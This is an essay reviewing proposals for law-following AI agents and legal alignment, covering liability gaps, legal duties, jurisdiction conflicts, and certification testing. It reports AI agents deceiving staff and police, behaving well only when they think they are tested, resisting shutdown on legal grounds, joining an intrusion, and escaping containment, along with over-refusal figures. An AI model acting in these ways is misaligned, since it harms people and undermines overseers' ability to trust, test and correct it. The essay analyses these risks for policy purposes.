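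Liability is also a weak check on governments. If a prison warden deliberately blocks a prisoner's prescribed medical treatment, the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably cover the damages. *Law-Following AI* replaces the warden with an AI agent that tricks the medical staff into withholding the treatment. The prisoner can't sue the AI agent because it isn't a person, and can't sue the staff because they didn't know. In a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner can't sue the state either. Legislators could close this gap by letting people sue governments over their AI agents, but damages do little for a prisoner who has already died without the treatment.

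### Building the law in

The law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that software design can make it difficult to break a rule, as a speed bump does, rather than punish people afterwards, as a speeding fine does. O'Keefe and his co-authors apply this idea to AI agents. Company law already does something similar. American states create companies only for lawful purposes, directors breach their duties if they deliberately cause a company to break the law, and a court can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

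For high-stakes uses, above all in government, the authors want every AI agent to pass a test of law-following before anyone may deploy it. They are undecided about requiring this of private companies, since a licensing system could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. They suggest several other measures:

- Developers could have to disclose which laws they instruct their AI agents to follow, and how reliably the AI agents do so.
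- Someone whom a henchman had tricked into a bad contract could cancel it.
- Government AI agents could refuse to deal with any AI agent that hadn't passed the test.
- Manufacturers could build chips that run only certified AI agents.
- Whoever controlled a henchman that broke the law could have to pay a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

The last of these would avoid Hugging Face's main problem with a negligence claim, which is that courts may not compensate its kind of loss.

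Designing AI agents to comply with the law also avoids some of the difficulty of proving intent. Before convicting someone of lying to the police, a prosecutor normally has to prove that the person knew the statement was false. After one of its models sent Philadelphia police a made-up murder tip, Anthropic only has to get its models to stop sending such tips, whether or not the model knew the tip was false. The paper makes the same point about false statements in business, arguing that the public should care more about preventing the harm than about whether the AI agent was morally to blame.

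They don't insist that AI agents obey every law. Murder matters much more than jaywalking, and they are open to letting agents take some legal risks. They leave many questions open, including which laws agents should have to obey. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) collects ideas from more than forty scholars who met to work on such questions, but it is not meant as a consensus report.

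### Actual duties or a comparison with humans

An AI agent can't currently break the law, because only persons have legal duties. LawAI says that telling an agent to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to follow it.

One way round this is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. People can reason this way about the King of England, who may be immune from prosecution but can still do things that would be illegal for anyone else. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent laws in California and New York use the same comparison. Both refer to the risk that an AI model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

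LawAI calls these duties "fictive" and prefers actual ones. For example, legislators might want to forbid AI agents from copying themselves, and comparing the agent to a human is useless there because no human could break such a rule. Actual duties would also help a victim who wants to hold a company liable for an AI agent as an employer is for an employee, because the agent could then commit the legal wrong that such a claim requires.

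Both arguments are more about how courts work than about control. Legislators could ban developers from letting their AI agents copy themselves, which would require no new kind of legal entity. A model that reliably refuses to hack will refuse whether the law forbids hacking by AI agents or only by people. The choice between actual and fictive duties could matter a lot to someone seeking damages, but it probably makes little difference to what the AI agent does.

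In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks it would be fairly easy to give AI agents actual legal duties. Spanish investment funds aren't legal persons, but they have their own tax numbers and separate assets, and a court or regulator can fine them. British unit trusts are similar. A regulator also has to approve these funds before they start, and could do the same for AI agents. But if the company behind an AI agent could keep the agent's separate fund small and owe nothing more, fining that fund would have the same weakness as electronic personhood.

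### Rules, methods and models

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues use the term "legal alignment" for a wider project, in which developers would borrow from law in three ways.

| What developers borrow | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal rules | An AI agent building a website checks the licence on a photograph before using it |
| Methods of interpretation | An AI system told to "respect privacy" considers similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction before deciding whether to unmask an anonymous account |
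| Models for trust and oversight | A financial assistant stays within the authority its user has given it, avoids conflicts of interest and asks when its instructions are unclear |

*Law-Following AI* argues that law is a better source of standards than a company's own list of values because the public has some say in it. Elected legislators make laws, and courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean, but no court can settle disputes about ethics in the same way. The paper uses a row over Google's Gemini model to show how controversial a developer's values can be. In early 2024, Google tried to make the model's pictures more diverse, and it produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943.

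A democracy has good reason to prefer that AI agents follow the law rather than their developers' values, but some laws are monstrous. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned AI system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. Somebody then has to decide which other laws are bad enough to disobey. If developers decide, the agent is again following their values. If the agent decides, it may disobey any law it disapproves of, which makes it harder to control. Testing laws against international human rights would narrow this discretion, but governments and courts disagree about those rights too.

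Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because, whatever their legal status, they will in practice either comply with the law or break it. He is less concerned with whether they formally have duties. He describes a founder who gives the work of a start-up to several AI agents and then stops supervising them. One collects data from websites, perhaps against their terms of service. Another borrows from patents to build a prototype, and a third writes forecasts for investors that may be optimistic enough to count as fraud.

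He expects AI agents to use contracts and courts as well, and to help write, interpret and enforce the law. That would make legal alignment partly circular, because AI agents could shape the rules meant to restrain them. Kolt and colleagues suggest keeping important legal decisions in human hands. This would keep the rules independent of the agents only if the humans understood the drafts they approved.

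### A vague law

The main American hacking law forbids access "without authorization" but doesn't define the phrase. Before the August ruling in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, a careful lawyer could have argued either way about whether the law allowed an AI agent to shop on a website with the customer's permission but not the site owner's.

An AI agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but *Law-Following AI* warns that it might reach very unusual conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide. This works reasonably well for shopping but badly for the many limits on government power that never come before a court. That weakness matters because the paper's greatest concern is AI henchmen in government.

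The methods of interpretation that Kolt and colleagues recommend would help, but lawyers disagree about those too. A judge who follows a statute's literal words may reach a different result from one who follows its purpose. Claude models have already explained away evidence about where they were, and a model trying to finish a task might be equally good at finding a method of interpretation that lets it continue.

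When an AI agent is copied, one wrong legal judgement can lead every copy to break the law. Suppose the agent estimates a 30% chance that shopping on the website is illegal, and its developer allows any action with a risk below 50%. If 1,000 people each took a 30% risk on a different, unrelated legal question, about 300 of them would break the law. If a million copies of one model face the same question, there is a 70% chance that none of them breaks the law and a 30% chance that they all do. But the developer needs to ask a human lawyer only once and can then give every copy the answer.

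### Two countries' laws

An American cloud company may have to obey a US warrant for a customer's emails even if it stores them in Germany, but European data protection law can forbid the company from handing them over. An AI agent that manages those emails may be unable to obey both laws, even by doing nothing, because ignoring the warrant is illegal.

Kolt and colleagues list several factors that could determine which country's law applies, such as where the AI system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are. In this example, those factors point to different countries. Human lawyers usually ask the court to change the warrant or wait for it to decide which law prevails. An AI agent would do best to stop and hand the problem to human lawyers, but it must first notice the conflict.

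The law can also conflict with an order to shut down. Suppose a court has told a company to preserve its records, and an engineer wants to switch off an AI agent in a way that will erase some of them. A law-following AI agent could reasonably refuse to delete the records itself. If it also blocked the engineer, it would be resisting a shutdown because it believed the law justified doing so, and it might be wrong. A legal duty for AI agents should therefore let them refuse to act, but not let them stop people from switching them off. O'Keefe and his co-authors mostly describe refusal, which is safer than resisting shutdown.

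### Harmless once, harmful in bulk

Someone who books tables at three restaurants for one evening and cancels two at the last minute causes a little trouble but breaks no law, so a law-following AI agent has no reason to refuse to do the same. If 100,000 agents do it on the same evening, 200,000 tables may stay empty.

Kolt and colleagues expect this kind of problem because legislators wrote most laws for people with limited time and intelligence. In financial markets, for example, they say many AI agents might learn to get round rules meant to stop humans from manipulating prices. A new law could limit how many tables an AI agent may book, and LawAI thinks this sort of rule would require actual duties. But a law could put the same limit on the booking company, or restaurants could charge a deposit.

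An AI agent that always obeys the law can also cause problems, because legislators often expect people to break a rule occasionally and the police to overlook it. For example, a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit may delay a passenger who urgently needs to get to a hospital. But Kolt and colleagues see an advantage in making AI agents follow rules written for humans, since this could slow the agents down enough for people to see what they are doing and intervene.

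### Good behaviour under test

Hernandez Delgado's main criticism of *Law-Following AI* is technical. The paper presents law as a more practical target for training than human values, but a developer can fail to make an AI agent care about either. An agent that learns the letter of the law may find loopholes, while learning the spirit requires it to work out what each law is for, which Hernandez Delgado thinks brings back the whole problem of teaching values.

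That is a little overstated, since the rules against extortion and breaking into computers are clear enough in most cases, and courts have spent centuries filling in the details. The point about training is harder to answer. Hernandez Delgado fears "performative compliance", in which an AI agent obeys the law only when it expects someone to check. Experiments have shown models recognising that they are being evaluated and strategically changing their behaviour.

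Suppose an AI agent breaks the law in 2% of tempting situations when it thinks nobody is checking, and never when it thinks somebody is. If it recognises 90% of a regulator's test scenarios as tests, it will break the law about twice in 1,000 scenarios. A regulator that allows five violations per 1,000 scenarios would certify it, but in unsupervised use it would break the law about 20 times in every 1,000 tempting situations.

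Hernandez Delgado recommends better tests for this kind of inconsistency, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model describes itself, and monitoring after deployment. Unpredictable checks on real work seem especially useful, because an AI agent that behaves well only when it expects a check would have to behave well most of the time. But blurring the line between tests and real work is also risky. The models in Anthropic's incidents did harm partly because they treated real computers as part of a test.

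### Does the training work?

AI agents can probably recall and apply enough law to avoid the most serious crimes. *Law-Following AI* gives legal test scores for GPT-4, a 2023 model, which applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then. Ignorance was also not the main problem in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's AI agents noted that the attack was probably outside their task.

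Researchers know much less about whether models obey the law while doing other work. Kolt and colleagues describe this as a new area of research. Most legal tests of models measure how well they perform legal tasks, and several compliance tests cover only one field, such as European data protection.

Refusal figures give a rough idea of the trade-off between blocking forbidden requests and allowing legitimate ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, refused 85% to 99% of forbidden requests and complied with 71% to 85% of permitted ones, depending on the test. The tests covered the company's content rules, which overlap only partly with the law. Even at a 99% refusal rate, the model would fail to refuse 10,000 of every million forbidden requests, and training it to refuse more of them may also make it refuse more legitimate ones.

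Research on training ethical behaviour is more recent and more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

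If the same is true of law, a developer would do better to teach an AI agent to give good legal advice than to train it on examples of compliance. The result also suggests a weakness in licensing tests. A developer that wants a certificate with little effort will train its AI agent on cases like those in the test, and the certificate may then be poor evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere. Regulators would have to change the test regularly or keep much of it secret.

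Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's results show that some training carries over to new situations, but they don't show that a developer can rely on this in a particular situation.

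AI agents may also behave differently in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied teams of AI agents doing software and consulting tasks and traced much of their unsafe behaviour to diffusion of responsibility. AI agents in teams checked less than those working alone, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one AI agent as the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating AI agent publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

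Human organisations often make one person responsible for a legal duty. British banks, for example, must name an officer who reports suspected money laundering. A developer could similarly make one AI agent in each team responsible for checking whether the team's plans are legal. In the Hugging Face intrusion, an AI agent that had paused over the harm went ahead when another posted "GO". It might have done better to ask an agent with this responsibility. But the responsible agent would probably be a copy of the same model as the rest of the team and could share their mistakes, and nobody could sue it for doing the job badly.

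### Directing the AI agent comes first

A developer can't direct an AI agent to follow the law unless it can already direct the agent, so built-in legal duties presuppose part of the control that they are supposed to provide. *Law-Following AI* accepts this, explaining that existing training methods can't guarantee that an AI agent will follow the law even if its developer and its user both want it to. The proposal doesn't include a way to make AI agents obey, but it will still be valuable if developers learn to direct them reliably, because it settles what an obedient agent should do when its user asks for something illegal.

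Developers can build some legal rules into the software around the model, where compliance depends less on what the model is trying to do. Kolt and colleagues suggest filters that check a proposed action against the law, and controls that give an AI agent access to medical or financial records only with the approvals a human would need. Requiring human confirmation could have saved PocketOS's database even though the AI agent was ignoring its instructions. These barriers work only if the AI agent can't get around them, and in July OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them.
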